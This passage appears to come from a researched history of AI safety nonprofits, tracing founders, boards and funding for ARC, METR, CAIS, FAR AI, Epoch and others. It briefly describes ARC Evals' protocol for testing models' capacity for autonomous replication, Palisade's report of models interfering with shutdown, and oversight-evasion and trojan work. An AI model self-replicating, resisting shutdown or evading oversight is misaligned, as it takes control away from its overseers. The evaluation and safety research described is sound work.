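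These founders may also keep ties to the company they left. A founder who still holds shares gains if the company does well. Friends or relatives may still work there, and some founders go on to advise their former employers. A departure agreement can also limit what a former employee says in public. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, at the risk of losing shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After the condition became public, OpenAI dropped it and said it would not take back anyone's vested shares.

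### Paul Christiano and the Alignment Research Center

Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and joined OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team working on language model alignment, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast. The OpenAI Foundation, whose board he joined much later, says he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. That is a simplification, since he took over the team only when another researcher, Geoffrey Irving, left.

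Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session held that spring, he explained that he wanted to do more theoretical work and that OpenAI was not the best place for it. He would probably have left sooner if Irving's departure hadn't put him in charge. Several colleagues left around the same time, which he said was not entirely a coincidence, because he had less reason to stay once many of the people he used to talk to had gone. He still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to apply safety methods to the latest models, which he had spent much of his time there trying to get started.

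Christiano announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in April 2021, after a few months of planning, research and time off. He was its only researcher and hoped to hire about two more that year. By early 2022 ARC had two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu. *ARC is hiring alignment theory researchers*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, advertised for one or two more at $150,000 to $400,000 a year. Applicants did not need a research background.

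ARC's researchers needed very little from AI companies for their early work. They would propose a method for training a trustworthy AI, then look for a plausible situation in which the method would fail. They could nearly always find one with pen and paper. Christiano expected his company contacts to matter later, once ARC had a method worth using. He planned to talk to people at the companies, consult for them, and advise outsiders who were pressing the companies to take alignment seriously.

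The same advertisement explained how ARC differed from MIRI. ARC wanted a method that would work however large AI models became, without making them much less capable. According to ARC, most MIRI researchers thought this impossible without some kind of philosophical breakthrough, while ARC's own researchers put the chances at perhaps 50%. The two groups were working on many of the same questions, and ARC was addressing readers who already knew MIRI's position.

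ARC's accounts suggest that Open Philanthropy was not its first funder. Open Philanthropy lists two grants to ARC, of $265,000 and $1.25 million. The larger was a two-year grant made in November 2022, after support given that March, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*. Give Freely's *Alignment Research Center* puts ARC's 2022 income at $4.47 million and its year-end net assets at $3.36 million. ARC spent about $1.43 million that year, based on figures from Siviq, a website that presents nonprofits' tax returns. It must therefore have begun 2022 with roughly $320,000, more than Open Philanthropy's entire first grant, so somebody was already paying for its work in 2021, possibly Christiano himself.

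Open Philanthropy's two grants come to only about a third of ARC's 2022 income, even if ARC counted all of the two-year grant in that year. Open Philanthropy had supplied 94% of Redwood's early money. ARC's other named donors were still close to effective altruism. Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center* lists $1.5 million from Effective Ventures Foundation USA, the legal home of several effective altruist projects. It also lists $1.25 million from Good Ventures. This is almost certainly Open Philanthropy's November 2022 grant, listed under the name of the foundation that paid for it.

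ARC's board was as small as Redwood's and shared two members with it. ARC's 2022 tax return lists Christiano, Karnofsky and Daniel Dewey, a former program officer at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky left the board in April 2023.

None of the three was paid in 2023. That is normal for Karnofsky and Dewey, who each worked about half an hour a week, but Christiano worked full time. ARC paid Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, about $304,000 that year. A founder who can go without a salary can start before a donor approves funding, which may be how ARC got through its first year.

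### From ARC's evaluation team to METR

Beth Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. METR's *Beth Barnes* describes her work with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting how AI improves as developers scale it up. At OpenAI she helped develop safety targets and checked code-writing models for signs of misalignment before their release. This work was similar to what METR does from outside the companies. She left OpenAI in 2022 and joined ARC, where she built up the evaluation project that became known as ARC Evals.

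The project was legally part of ARC but largely separate from its theoretical work. Christiano and Karnofsky advised it. Unlike ARC's theorists, Barnes's team needed AI companies to cooperate. Its first two partners were OpenAI, where she and Christiano had both previously worked, and Anthropic, which their former colleagues had founded. The companies had their own reasons to want an outside test, but a team of strangers would probably have found it harder to get access to the models so early.

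The team concentrated on what it called autonomous replication, a model's ability to keep itself running on a rented server, get money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. According to ARC Evals' first website, testers gave a model a task that would be a step toward this, such as installing the best available open-source language model on a server. The model proposed an action, and the testers ran it if it was safe and legal, then gave the model the output so it could propose the next one. If an action could do real harm, the testers simulated the result. When a model tried to send an email, for example, the message went to one of the researchers, who wrote the reply.

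Even the best public models seemed unable to complete fairly basic steps. The team warned that its tests weren't yet robust, partly because it had not given the models extra training to fix their weaknesses, which might have been enough for a failing model to pass.

Christiano had not founded ARC to run evaluations, but by 2023 they made up most of its spending, according to that year's tax return. ARC's total spending rose from about $1.4 million in 2022 to $6.3 million in 2023. The return lists $938,000 for theoretical research, which leaves about $4.2 million of program spending for evaluations.

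METR's *Updates* dates the team's plan to leave ARC to September 19, 2023, and its new name to December 4. The legal separation took longer. In its 2023 tax return, ARC expected the new entity to form in 2024, and METR's first separate return covers that year. According to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, Barnes received $172,737 from METR in 2024 and $75,637 from a related organization. Several of her colleagues' pay was split similarly. The related organization was presumably ARC, which would mean ARC kept them on its payroll for the first few months of the year.

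METR's first funder is hard to identify because its early money passed through ARC, its former host. Cause IQ lists one gift specifically for the evaluation team, $1.846 million from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs pledge to donate part of what they make from their companies. In 2024, METR took in $13.6 million, nearly all of it donations, and spent $8.2 million. ARC made a single grant that year, of about $4.5 million, but the recipient isn't listed in Grantable's summary of the filing. If the grant went to METR, it made up about a third of METR's income for the year.

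Some of ARC's advisers also stayed on. METR's *Paul Christiano* records that he served as a board member and technical adviser before leaving. The 2024 return lists Adam Gleave, the chief executive of FAR AI, as an unpaid director. Karnofsky remained an unpaid adviser, and METR's *Holden Karnofsky* discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and through her has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI, the first two companies whose models the team tested. Karnofsky, who came from philanthropy, had the largest disclosed financial tie to the companies, though readers worried about METR's independence might look first at Barnes's old jobs.

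### Palisade, the AI Futures Project and AVERI

Jeffrey Ladish helped build Anthropic's information security program and then founded Palisade Research, which was publishing by 2023. Palisade shows policymakers and the public potentially dangerous things AI models can do. In 2025, it reported experiments in which some models interfered with attempts to shut them down. Ladish was a security specialist rather than an AI researcher, and he took part in rationalist discussions before Anthropic existed. In 2020, he posted an essay on LessWrong arguing that nuclear war was unlikely to cause human extinction.

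Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander among its authors. Before joining OpenAI in 2022, Kokotajlo worked at AI Impacts and then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group with roots in effective altruism. His interest in forecasting and his method predate his time at OpenAI. He had published a similar year-by-year scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, on LessWrong in August 2021. Working at OpenAI gave his later forecasts more authority, and the dispute over his shares made him well known.

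Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI and advised it on preparing for AGI, left in October 2024 and announced the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that Brundage had spent seven years at the company. That must be rounded up, because he was still at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in February 2018, when he published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* as first author.

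AVERI wants independent auditors to examine AI companies but does not plan to do the audits itself. Brundage calls it a think tank and expects accounting firms, testing firms or startups to do the auditing. He and more than 30 co-authors published a framework of four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest resembles today's outside testing, in which testers have limited access. The highest would be strict enough for governments to rely on in an international agreement.

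Brundage draws on what he saw at OpenAI. He told Kahn that nobody forced AI companies to bring in outside experts and that "they kind of write their own rules." Because he advised OpenAI for years, his complaint is harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding of how these companies work than an outsider's would be.

By its launch AVERI had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff over two years. Its funders included:

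- Coefficient Giving
- Halcyon Futures
- Fathom
- Good Forever Foundation
- Sympatico Ventures
- the AI Underwriting Company
- Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator
- Craig Falls

Besides Coefficient Giving, AVERI's donors include some with a commercial interest in AI audits. One is the AI Underwriting Company, a specialized insurer that writes standards for AI. Brundage says it values audits as a way to check whether companies comply with those standards, so it would benefit if AVERI succeeded.

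AVERI has also accepted donations from current and former employees of leading AI companies, but not from their executives. It needs a rule against such gifts somewhat less than METR does because it will not grade particular companies, though it hopes to shape the standards others use to grade them. Brundage thinks these donors want more accountability because they "know where the bodies are buried".

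### Resolution and Sampura Research

By mid-2026, a new nonprofit could raise more than any earlier founder in the field had started with. Resolution, which began in June 2026 as Sequent, aims to use AI to speed up theoretical and experimental research on alignment. In July, its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* described $108 million without conditions and $52 million more that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The unconditional part alone is about 400 times Open Philanthropy's first grant to ARC.

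The money is meant to narrow the gap with AI companies in computing power and pay. Resolution plans to buy a great deal of computing power, though not for training large models, and to pay well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer. It still won't match the shares that leading companies give their staff. Researchers who once had to join a company for these resources could now find many of them at a nonprofit.

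The grant also leaves Resolution dependent on one donor, as Redwood was, because Coefficient Giving is its only initial funder. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Resolution hopes to find other large donors once it has results. In the meantime, it will pass some of the money on to other alignment researchers, which makes it a small grantmaker itself. The announcement covers money and hiring rather than the founders' careers, so it doesn't by itself show that they came from AI companies.

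Rishub Jain, who left Google DeepMind in May, and Joshua Jacob, another former Google employee, launched Sampura Research in summer 2026. They have raised $6.5 million, with a further $4.2 million pledged, and Coefficient Giving is funding the work for 18 months. They plan to build a "judge" that combines people and AI to catch unsafe behavior in other AI systems. For example, it might call in a person whenever the AI is unsure. Jain thinks a model will find it harder to learn to evade oversight if people are involved from the start, though both founders accept that AI alone may do the job best.

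### Which came first, the company or the community?

The term "industry founders" identifies these people only by the employer they left. Several of them belonged to effective altruist or rationalist circles before they joined an AI company, and some may have joined because of what they already believed. If so, counting founders by their last employer would exaggerate how much of the field came from industry. The table lists each founder's affiliations in chronological order.

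| Founder | Before the company | Company | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | LessWrong; doctorate at Berkeley | OpenAI, 2017 to January 2021 | ARC, 2021 |
| Beth Barnes | No earlier post in METR's biography | DeepMind and OpenAI, until 2022 | ARC Evals, then METR |
| Jeffrey Ladish | LessWrong | Anthropic | Palisade Research |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI Impacts; Center on Long-Term Risk | OpenAI, 2022 to April 2024 | AI Futures Project |
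| Miles Brundage | FHI | OpenAI, 2018 to October 2024 | AVERI, 2026 |
| Rishub Jain | No earlier affiliation reported | Google DeepMind, until May 2026 | Sampura Research, 2026 |

Christiano's career supports the argument. Before OpenAI hired him in 2017, he had written for LessWrong readers as a student, been first author of *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) with Yudkowsky and two others, and published a 2016 essay on "prosaic" alignment, the approach that Redwood later adopted. When he left OpenAI, he said of theoretical alignment research that he had "generally expected to transition back to this work eventually". EA Forum's *Paul Christiano* also lists roles as a research associate at FHI and a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, but it gives no dates for them, so it is unclear whether he held them before joining OpenAI.

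Paul Christiano could plausibly have started ARC's theoretical program without ever having worked at a company, but his work at OpenAI gave him a standing among machine-learning researchers that essays on LessWrong would not have. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgments of its behavior. METR, by contrast, depended on the companies for both its founder's experience and its early access to models.

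Brundage is harder to classify because he came to OpenAI from FHI, and a post at FHI could count as evidence for either the academic or the effective altruist network.

The argument fails in Jain's case, at least on the public record, because he came to safety research through his job, though he may have had friends in effective altruism all along. He worked on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and moved to the company's AI safety team in 2023. In a 2024 paper, he and his colleagues found that people and AI together were modestly better than AI alone at spotting problems. Some of the team were discouraged, but Jain left the team to continue the work in his own time, paying for some of the computing power himself.

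Effective altruism became involved at the end, through funding. Jain had thought of working as an independent researcher and asked Coefficient Giving for a small grant to cover his expenses. Jake Mendel, a program officer there, says the funder encouraged Jain to submit a more ambitious proposal.

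## Two nonprofits founded by Berkeley doctoral students: FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety

Adam Gleave and Dan Hendrycks both finished doctorates at Berkeley in 2022, and each co-founded a nonprofit that year. Gleave started FAR AI with Karl Berzins, and Hendrycks started the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) with Oliver Zhang.

Doctoral students graduate with a research subject, co-authors and publications that other scientists can judge, but they still need a donor to pay for an office and staff if they start an organization. Gleave and Hendrycks had different advisers, but Open Philanthropy helped pay for both of their doctorates.

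### Stuart Russell's center

Gleave belonged to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell launched at Berkeley in 2016. Russell co-wrote one of the most widely used textbooks on AI. Seven other professors joined the project, from Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan.

CHAI works mainly on getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a goal and the program finds behavior that achieves it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program infers people's goals from their behavior. CHAI's researchers extended this idea to a game in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. In a related model, they found that a machine unsure of what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, because their decision to do so is evidence of what they want.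 Students who joined the center could work on problems like these, which have a mathematical form and suit ordinary computer science papers.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened with $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy, spread over five years. In *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016*, Open Philanthropy wrote that a well-funded center at a major university would help establish AI safety as part of mainstream AI research and might lead more researchers to make a career of it. It also thought Russell was more focused on the risks it cared about than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority.

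Such support was scarce within universities. David Krueger, an AI professor, told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed work on alignment and existential risk as "very fringe". Another researcher compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but most of that money was already committed. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce a center without substantial new funding, and it knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon. CHAI is part of a public university, but it probably would not have opened in 2016 without Open Philanthropy, the main funder in effective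 altruism.

The grant came to about $1.1 million a year, but Russell expected to spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in the first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy estimated a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of its technical advisers.

Open Philanthropy then gave a $200,000 supplement, which it describes as support for graduate students and postdocs. The grant came through Daniel Dewey, who later sat on ARC's board. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal of $11,955,246 over five years, partly to expand student training.

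The EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* reports that by June 2022, Open Philanthropy had given CHAI more than $17.1 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Effective Altruism Funds had together given about $900,000. Open Philanthropy gave 95% of this combined total, about the same as its share of Redwood's early funding, although the total leaves out donors such as the Leverhulme Trust. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) credits "gifts from independent donors", which is accurate but doesn't show how much came from one of them.

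Few people who train at CHAI seem to go on to found nonprofits. When CHAI (2021) congratulated five departing members, Dylan Hadfield-Menell was becoming an assistant professor at MIT and Karthika Mohan at Oregon State University. Thanard Kurutach was going to the self-driving car company Cruise, Cody Wild was going to Google Research, and Steven Wang was starting a master's degree. The sample is small, but it shows that someone leaving CHAI could find a good job at a university or a company, so Gleave did not have to start an organization to have a career.

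### FAR AI

Gleave came to Berkeley with a master's degree from Cambridge and wrote a doctorate under Russell. Gleave notes in *Adam Gleave* that he also spent time at DeepMind before FAR AI, working with Jan Leike, who had been at FHI, and Geoffrey Irving, who preceded Paul Christiano as a team leader at OpenAI. By 2022, Gleave therefore knew people in a leading university group and in the industry.

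Foresight Institute's *Adam Gleave* describes FAR AI's purpose as helping to "incubate and accelerate new alignment research agendas". A doctoral student usually spends years on one line of research chosen to fit the adviser's interests, whereas an organization that incubates several can hire staff for each and drop the ones that fail. FAR AI's published work covers robustness, interpretability and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

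Open Philanthropy first supported Gleave with a doctoral fellowship, before FAR AI existed. Because the fellowship funded a student, it doesn't show who made the first grant to the organization. FAR AI later raised over $30 million from several funders. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, it says that having a variety of donors protects its independence. An organization with several large donors is more likely to survive losing one. Redwood would have found it very hard to survive such a loss in 2022.

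By March 2025, according to *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, the board consisted of Gleave, Berzins and Sawyer Bernath, and CHAI's executive director, Mark Nitzberg, was an adviser. The two founders could outvote the third director. No leader of Open Philanthropy had a seat, whereas Holden Karnofsky had one at Redwood. This list dates from about three years after the founding, so the original board may have been different. Nitzberg's role is better evidence of a continuing tie to Berkeley than Gleave's, because Gleave had already left the university.

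FAR AI also runs a shared office in Berkeley, much as Redwood did with Constellation. Within a few years of graduating, Gleave was helping to oversee organizations founded by other people, as a board member of METR, the Safe AI Forum and the London Initiative for Safe AI.

FAR AI also has links to CAIS. The page *Dan Hendrycks* on FAR AI's website lists papers that Hendrycks wrote with its researchers, including one from 2025 on the risks of AI models that anyone can download. Bri Treece, who was chief operating officer of CAIS, has since joined FAR AI's board.

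### Dan Hendrycks and the founding of CAIS

Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt, not Russell, advised Hendrycks, according to his Berkeley home page. Neither was among the professors in CHAI's founding grant. Steinhardt also advised Redwood and defended it against its critics in 2023.

Hendrycks had a strong scientific record well before CAIS. In 2016, two years before finishing a bachelor's degree at the University of Chicago, he and Kevin Gimpel introduced the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), a function that determines how strongly each unit in a neural network responds to its input. Developers used it in BERT and GPT-3, two of the best-known language models of their time.

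At Berkeley in 2020, Hendrycks led the paper that introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test of language models' knowledge across many subjects that became a standard way to compare models. His co-authors included Song, Steinhardt and Mantas Mazeika. Mazeika had already written with Hendrycks, and in 2023 he helped write CAIS's overview of catastrophic AI risks. Hendrycks could therefore start CAIS with a collaborator from his doctoral years.

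Hendrycks held fellowships from the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy as a doctoral student. In 2023, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Dan Hendrycks*, he became an early-career fellow in its AI2050 program, with both Berkeley and CAIS as his institutions. Two of these funders, the National Science Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, did not come out of effective altruism.

Hendrycks nevertheless came to AI safety partly through effective altruism. VentureBeat reported in July 2023 that he had attributed his interest in the field to taking part in 80,000 Hours, a careers program associated with the movement. He has also named Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an influence. But he told the Boston Globe, also in July 2023, that he had never been an adherent of effective altruism and that AI safety could stand apart from it. He later criticized the movement openly.

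These statements are compatible, because a careers program can persuade someone that one problem is important without converting them to a whole philosophy of giving. According to the same VentureBeat article, Sam Altman of OpenAI also completed the 80,000 Hours course and has criticized effective altruism. Hendrycks probably found the subject through the program, but his participation is weak evidence of what he believed by 2022.

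CAIS began in April 2022. Its tax return for that year, reproduced in Intellispect's *Center For Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc*, lists three directors. Hendrycks, the president, worked full time for $119,465. Zhang, the treasurer, and Rune Kvist each worked five hours a week without pay. Like the boards of Redwood and ARC, the CAIS board had three members, including the person who ran the organization, but Karnofsky was not on it.

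CAIS's activities in its first year were mostly academic. It held a workshop that drew over 140 papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It ran a competition to detect trojans, hidden behaviors that an attacker has planted in a model, and received more than 1,200 entries from 70 teams. It also started a fellowship for philosophers to work on the concepts behind AI safety.

CAIS had five employees at the end of 2022. It had raised $6.66 million and spent $817,000, which left enough to run at that level for about seven more years. By September 2023, it had more than a dozen employees, according to the TIME article *Dan Hendrycks*.

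### Testing the claim of 90%

VentureBeat wrote in July 2023 that CAIS got over 90% of its funding through Open Philanthropy, but did not explain the calculation or say what period it covered. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* lists four awards totaling about $12.5 million. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which draws on funders' tax filings, shows two of them as payments from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants.

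| Open Philanthropy award | Amount | Year of payment in Good Ventures' filings |
|---|---|---|
| General support, November 2022 | $5,160,000 | 2023 |
| Philosophy fellowship and NeurIPS prizes | $1,433,000 | Not listed |
| General support, 2023 | $4,025,729 | 2023 |
| Exit grant, October 2023 | $1,866,559 | Not listed |

The $5.16 million grant, equal to 77% of CAIS's 2022 income, was probably not part of that income. Good Ventures' filings date the payment to 2023. Charities normally list a promised but unpaid grant as money receivable, and CAIS's balance sheet at the end of 2022 lists none. Most of the first year's money therefore seems to have come from other sources. CAIS's return does not name its donors, but one was the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022.

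The claim is better supported for 2023. Grantable finds $10.7 million in grants to CAIS that year, 86% of it from Good Ventures. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety* lists another $909,000 grant, from Founders Pledge, but gives no year. If that grant was also made in 2023, Good Ventures' share falls to 79%.

But Open Philanthropy's share could be higher than Good Ventures'. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages charitable accounts for many donors, gave CAIS $1,455,200 in 2023, close to the $1.433 million award missing from Good Ventures' filings. If the award passed through one of those accounts, Open Philanthropy's share of the 2023 grants would be about 92%, even with the Founders Pledge money included.

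The 90% figure is therefore plausible for the money CAIS was receiving when VentureBeat published it, but probably too high for everything CAIS had raised since its founding. Open Philanthropy's first three awards come to $10.6 million. If all three were made by July 2023 and none counted toward 2022, they would be about 61% of the total once the $6.66 million from 2022 is added. Any other gifts in 2023 would lower that share. Grantable's figures also leave out gifts that individuals made directly, so no exact percentage is possible.

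### From the extinction statement to SB 1047

CAIS became widely known in May 2023, when it published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 500 academics and industry leaders signed it. The statement didn't propose a law or specify how AI might cause extinction, which made it easier for people who agreed on little else to sign.

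Some researchers objected to the emphasis on extinction. Kyunghyun Cho, a professor at New York University, told VentureBeat that it was "sucking the air out of the room" and distracting people from the real benefits and harms of current AI. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech complained that people often reported existential threats as fact. Many of the signatories were prominent AI researchers, so the dispute was partly among academics rather than between academics and effective altruists.

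That July, Hendrycks became safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's new AI company. CAIS had warned in its newsletter that a new company from Musk would probably increase competition and leave less time for safety. Hendrycks wrote to a senior xAI employee to ask about the company's plans, and the conversation led to the job. He told TIME that the warning still applied. To avoid a conflict of interest, he took a salary of $1 a year and no shares, though he still led a safety charity that might criticize the company.

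Also in July, CAIS's leaders formed a second, legally separate organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. US tax law limits how much a charity can lobby. The Action Fund is instead a 501(c)(4) organization, which can make lobbying its main work but whose donors cannot deduct their gifts from their taxes. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* reports that the fund raised $718,870 in 2023 and spent $139,139. It had two employees. Varun Krovi was its paid director, while Hendrycks and Treece, who also helped run CAIS, were its unpaid president and secretary.

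Nathan Calvin, CAIS's senior policy counsel, said that policymakers had been contacting CAIS and that it wanted "a vehicle that could do more direct policy work". One of those policymakers was Scott Wiener, a California state senator. In February 2024, Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. The Action Fund became one of the bill's sponsors, which in California are outside groups that back a bill and often help develop it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

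Calvin's explanation appears in From the New World's *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, an essay by an opponent of the bill. The essay alleges that CAIS and Hendrycks "drafted the bill in all but name" and emphasizes that CAIS had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy. Calvin's explanation confirms that Wiener approached CAIS for help but doesn't establish who wrote the bill's text.

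The grants are also weaker evidence than the essay implies. Open Philanthropy gave to the charity, not to the Action Fund. Four months before Wiener introduced the bill, it had made an exit grant, which funders usually make when they are ending regular support. CAIS may still have been spending the earlier money in 2024, and the support had helped it become an organization that a senator would consult, but this doesn't show that Open Philanthropy paid for the bill.

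### Academic founders and effective altruist money

People who focus on the founders tend to see FAR AI and CAIS as academic organizations. Gleave and Hendrycks had doctorates from a leading university, and AI developers used some of Hendrycks's work regardless of their views on extinction risk. CAIS spent its first year on a workshop, a competition and a fellowship, all familiar academic activities.

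Critics who look at the funding see these nonprofits as branches of effective altruism. Cho said that the movement was "actually driving the whole thing around AGI and existential risk". The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru argued more broadly in Wired in 2022 that donations from a few wealthy people had shaped the field's priorities, to the detriment of marginalized groups. On this view, a founder's loyalty to the movement matters little, because donors decide which founders get to build an organization.

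The history of CHAI supports part of Gebru's argument. Open Philanthropy paid to open the center, where Gleave trained, gave both Gleave and Hendrycks fellowships, and later became a major donor to CAIS. Doctoral training in AI safety at Berkeley was therefore not entirely independent of the funder.

Open Philanthropy may have made the founders' careers in AI safety easier without being the reason for their academic success. Russell was a leading figure in AI long before 2016, and Hendrycks published GELU before starting at Berkeley. The National Science Foundation also supported Hendrycks.

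Funding is also an unreliable guide to what recipients believe. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, more than twice its four awards to CAIS combined, but few people would call OpenAI an effective altruist organization because of it. A doctorate is similarly weak evidence of why someone chose their subject. The careers program explains more about Hendrycks's choice than his degree does.

In 2023, most of the identifiable grants to CAIS came from Good Ventures. For 2024, Grantable lists no grants from Good Ventures. It lists $333,333 from OpenAI's nonprofit, $360,869 from Georgetown University for a share of a research project, and just over $1 million through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The foundation's name doesn't show who originally gave the money.

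## Epoch AI and Apollo Research under Rethink Priorities

Epoch AI and Apollo Research began as projects of the charity Rethink Priorities, which fiscally sponsored each of them for more than two years. CAIS, by contrast, had its own board and filed its own tax return in its first year.

### How sponsorship works

A new team that sets up its own charity can spend months on the paperwork, and it still needs accounts, payroll and perhaps visas. A sponsor already has systems for these and lets the team use them.

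Teams seeking support from Rethink Priorities first fill in a short form. According to Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025*, applicants should already have funding or expect to get some, and their work should fit Rethink Priorities' mission. Rethink Priorities will review grant applications but won't write them or speak to funders on a team's behalf, so the founders have to raise their own money.

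Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* gives 14% as the current typical starting rate for the sponsor's fee on new projects. On a $1.5 million grant, that would be $210,000, about what Apollo expected one researcher in London to cost for a year. Epoch and Apollo may have paid a different rate.

Donors to a sponsored project pay the sponsor. While Rethink Priorities sponsored Apollo Research, Apollo asked donors to send their gifts there with an email marking the money for Apollo. Rethink Priorities then assigned all of it to Apollo, and the gifts were tax-deductible for American donors because Rethink Priorities was a charity. The sponsorship fee presumably came out of Apollo's budget afterwards.

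Rethink Priorities also employs the researchers, through its American or British legal entity or, in other countries, through a firm that hires staff on its behalf. By the end of 2025, it had taken on 114 people for its projects, recruited 42 of them itself and made 32 successful visa applications.

The founders keep control of the project's decisions, but the sponsor has authority through "fiduciary oversight", the duty to see that charitable money is spent properly. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another group sponsored by Rethink Priorities, described itself as accountable to Rethink Priorities' board.

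A project leaves its sponsor by forming its own corporation and moving its staff, contracts and money there. The sponsor can transfer what the project has built to a new charity, but a for-profit company has to pay for it, because a charity can't give its assets away to investors. When Apollo Research left in January 2026 to become a public benefit corporation, an outside firm valued the intellectual property the company wanted, and the company bought it at that price. The money still on the nonprofit side has to go to the nonprofit's mission.

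### Rethink Priorities' place in effective altruism

Rethink Priorities, founded in 2018, does research for funders and charities on subjects including animal welfare, global health and AI. It grew from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to nearly 50 in four years and came to see administration as one of its strengths. Impala's *Rethink Priorities* dates the organization's sponsorship program to July 2022.

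When Rethink Priorities announced the program, it said it wanted to help "promising EA initiatives", especially longtermist ones. Besides Epoch, its first projects included EA Pathfinder, which advised mid-career professionals who wanted to work in effective altruism, and Condor Camp, which introduced Brazilian students to the movement's ideas. In 2023, Rethink Priorities also sponsored the Insect Institute and Consultants for Impact, formerly the Effective Altruism Consulting Network.

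New teams could have chosen other sponsors. Rethink Charity decided to close its own sponsorship program in 2022 because other organizations could do the job as well or better for a similar price. It named Rethink Priorities as one of the sponsors aligned with effective altruism, and noted that many of the movement's projects were choosing well-established sponsors that competed on cost.

Open Philanthropy, which funded the projects Rethink Priorities sponsored, also gave Rethink Priorities $2.1 million in 2024 for its research programs and IAPS.

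### The volunteers who became Epoch AI

Epoch grew out of a spare-time project. Henshall, a TIME journalist, traces it in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* (2024) to Jaime Sevilla, a Spanish student who began a doctorate in AI at the University of Aberdeen in 2020. Stuck at home during the pandemic, Sevilla noticed that nobody was systematically tracking trends in machine learning. He and Pablo Villalobos began reading hundreds of papers and recording how much computing power and data developers had used to train each important model. The two had met years earlier, when Villalobos attended a talk on rationality and AI that Sevilla gave at his own former high school.

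Sevilla paused his doctorate and called for volunteers. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* dates the volunteer group to 2021. In early 2022, the group published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which used data on more than 100 models to show how fast the computing power used in training had grown. The Economist and the OECD picked up the work. At a retreat that April, the group decided to form an organization and chose its name with help from a Twitter poll.

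Henshall credits Sevilla with founding Epoch, but Epoch AI named seven founders at its launch:

| Founder | Role at Epoch | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Jaime Sevilla | Director | Mathematics and computer engineering; doctoral student at Aberdeen |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Associate director | MIT's Future Tech Lab; the forecasting site Metaculus; the Future of Humanity Institute |
| Lennart Heim | Strategy specialist | Later a researcher at the think tank RAND |
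| Pablo Villalobos | Staff researcher | Mathematics and computer science; software engineering |
| Edu Roldán | Senior software engineer | Software development |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Research fellow | Doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany |
| Anson Ho | Staff researcher | Physics degree from St Andrews |

Besiroglu had a direct tie to FHI. Sevilla became an affiliate of the Cambridge center that FHI's administrator had helped to start, according to CSER's *Jaime Sevilla*. It also lists him as interim director of a group working on catastrophic risks in Spanish-speaking countries.

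Epoch had two advisers at its launch, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy and Neil Thompson, a researcher at MIT. It also worked closely with Open Philanthropy and with the AI governance team at its sponsor, Rethink Priorities.

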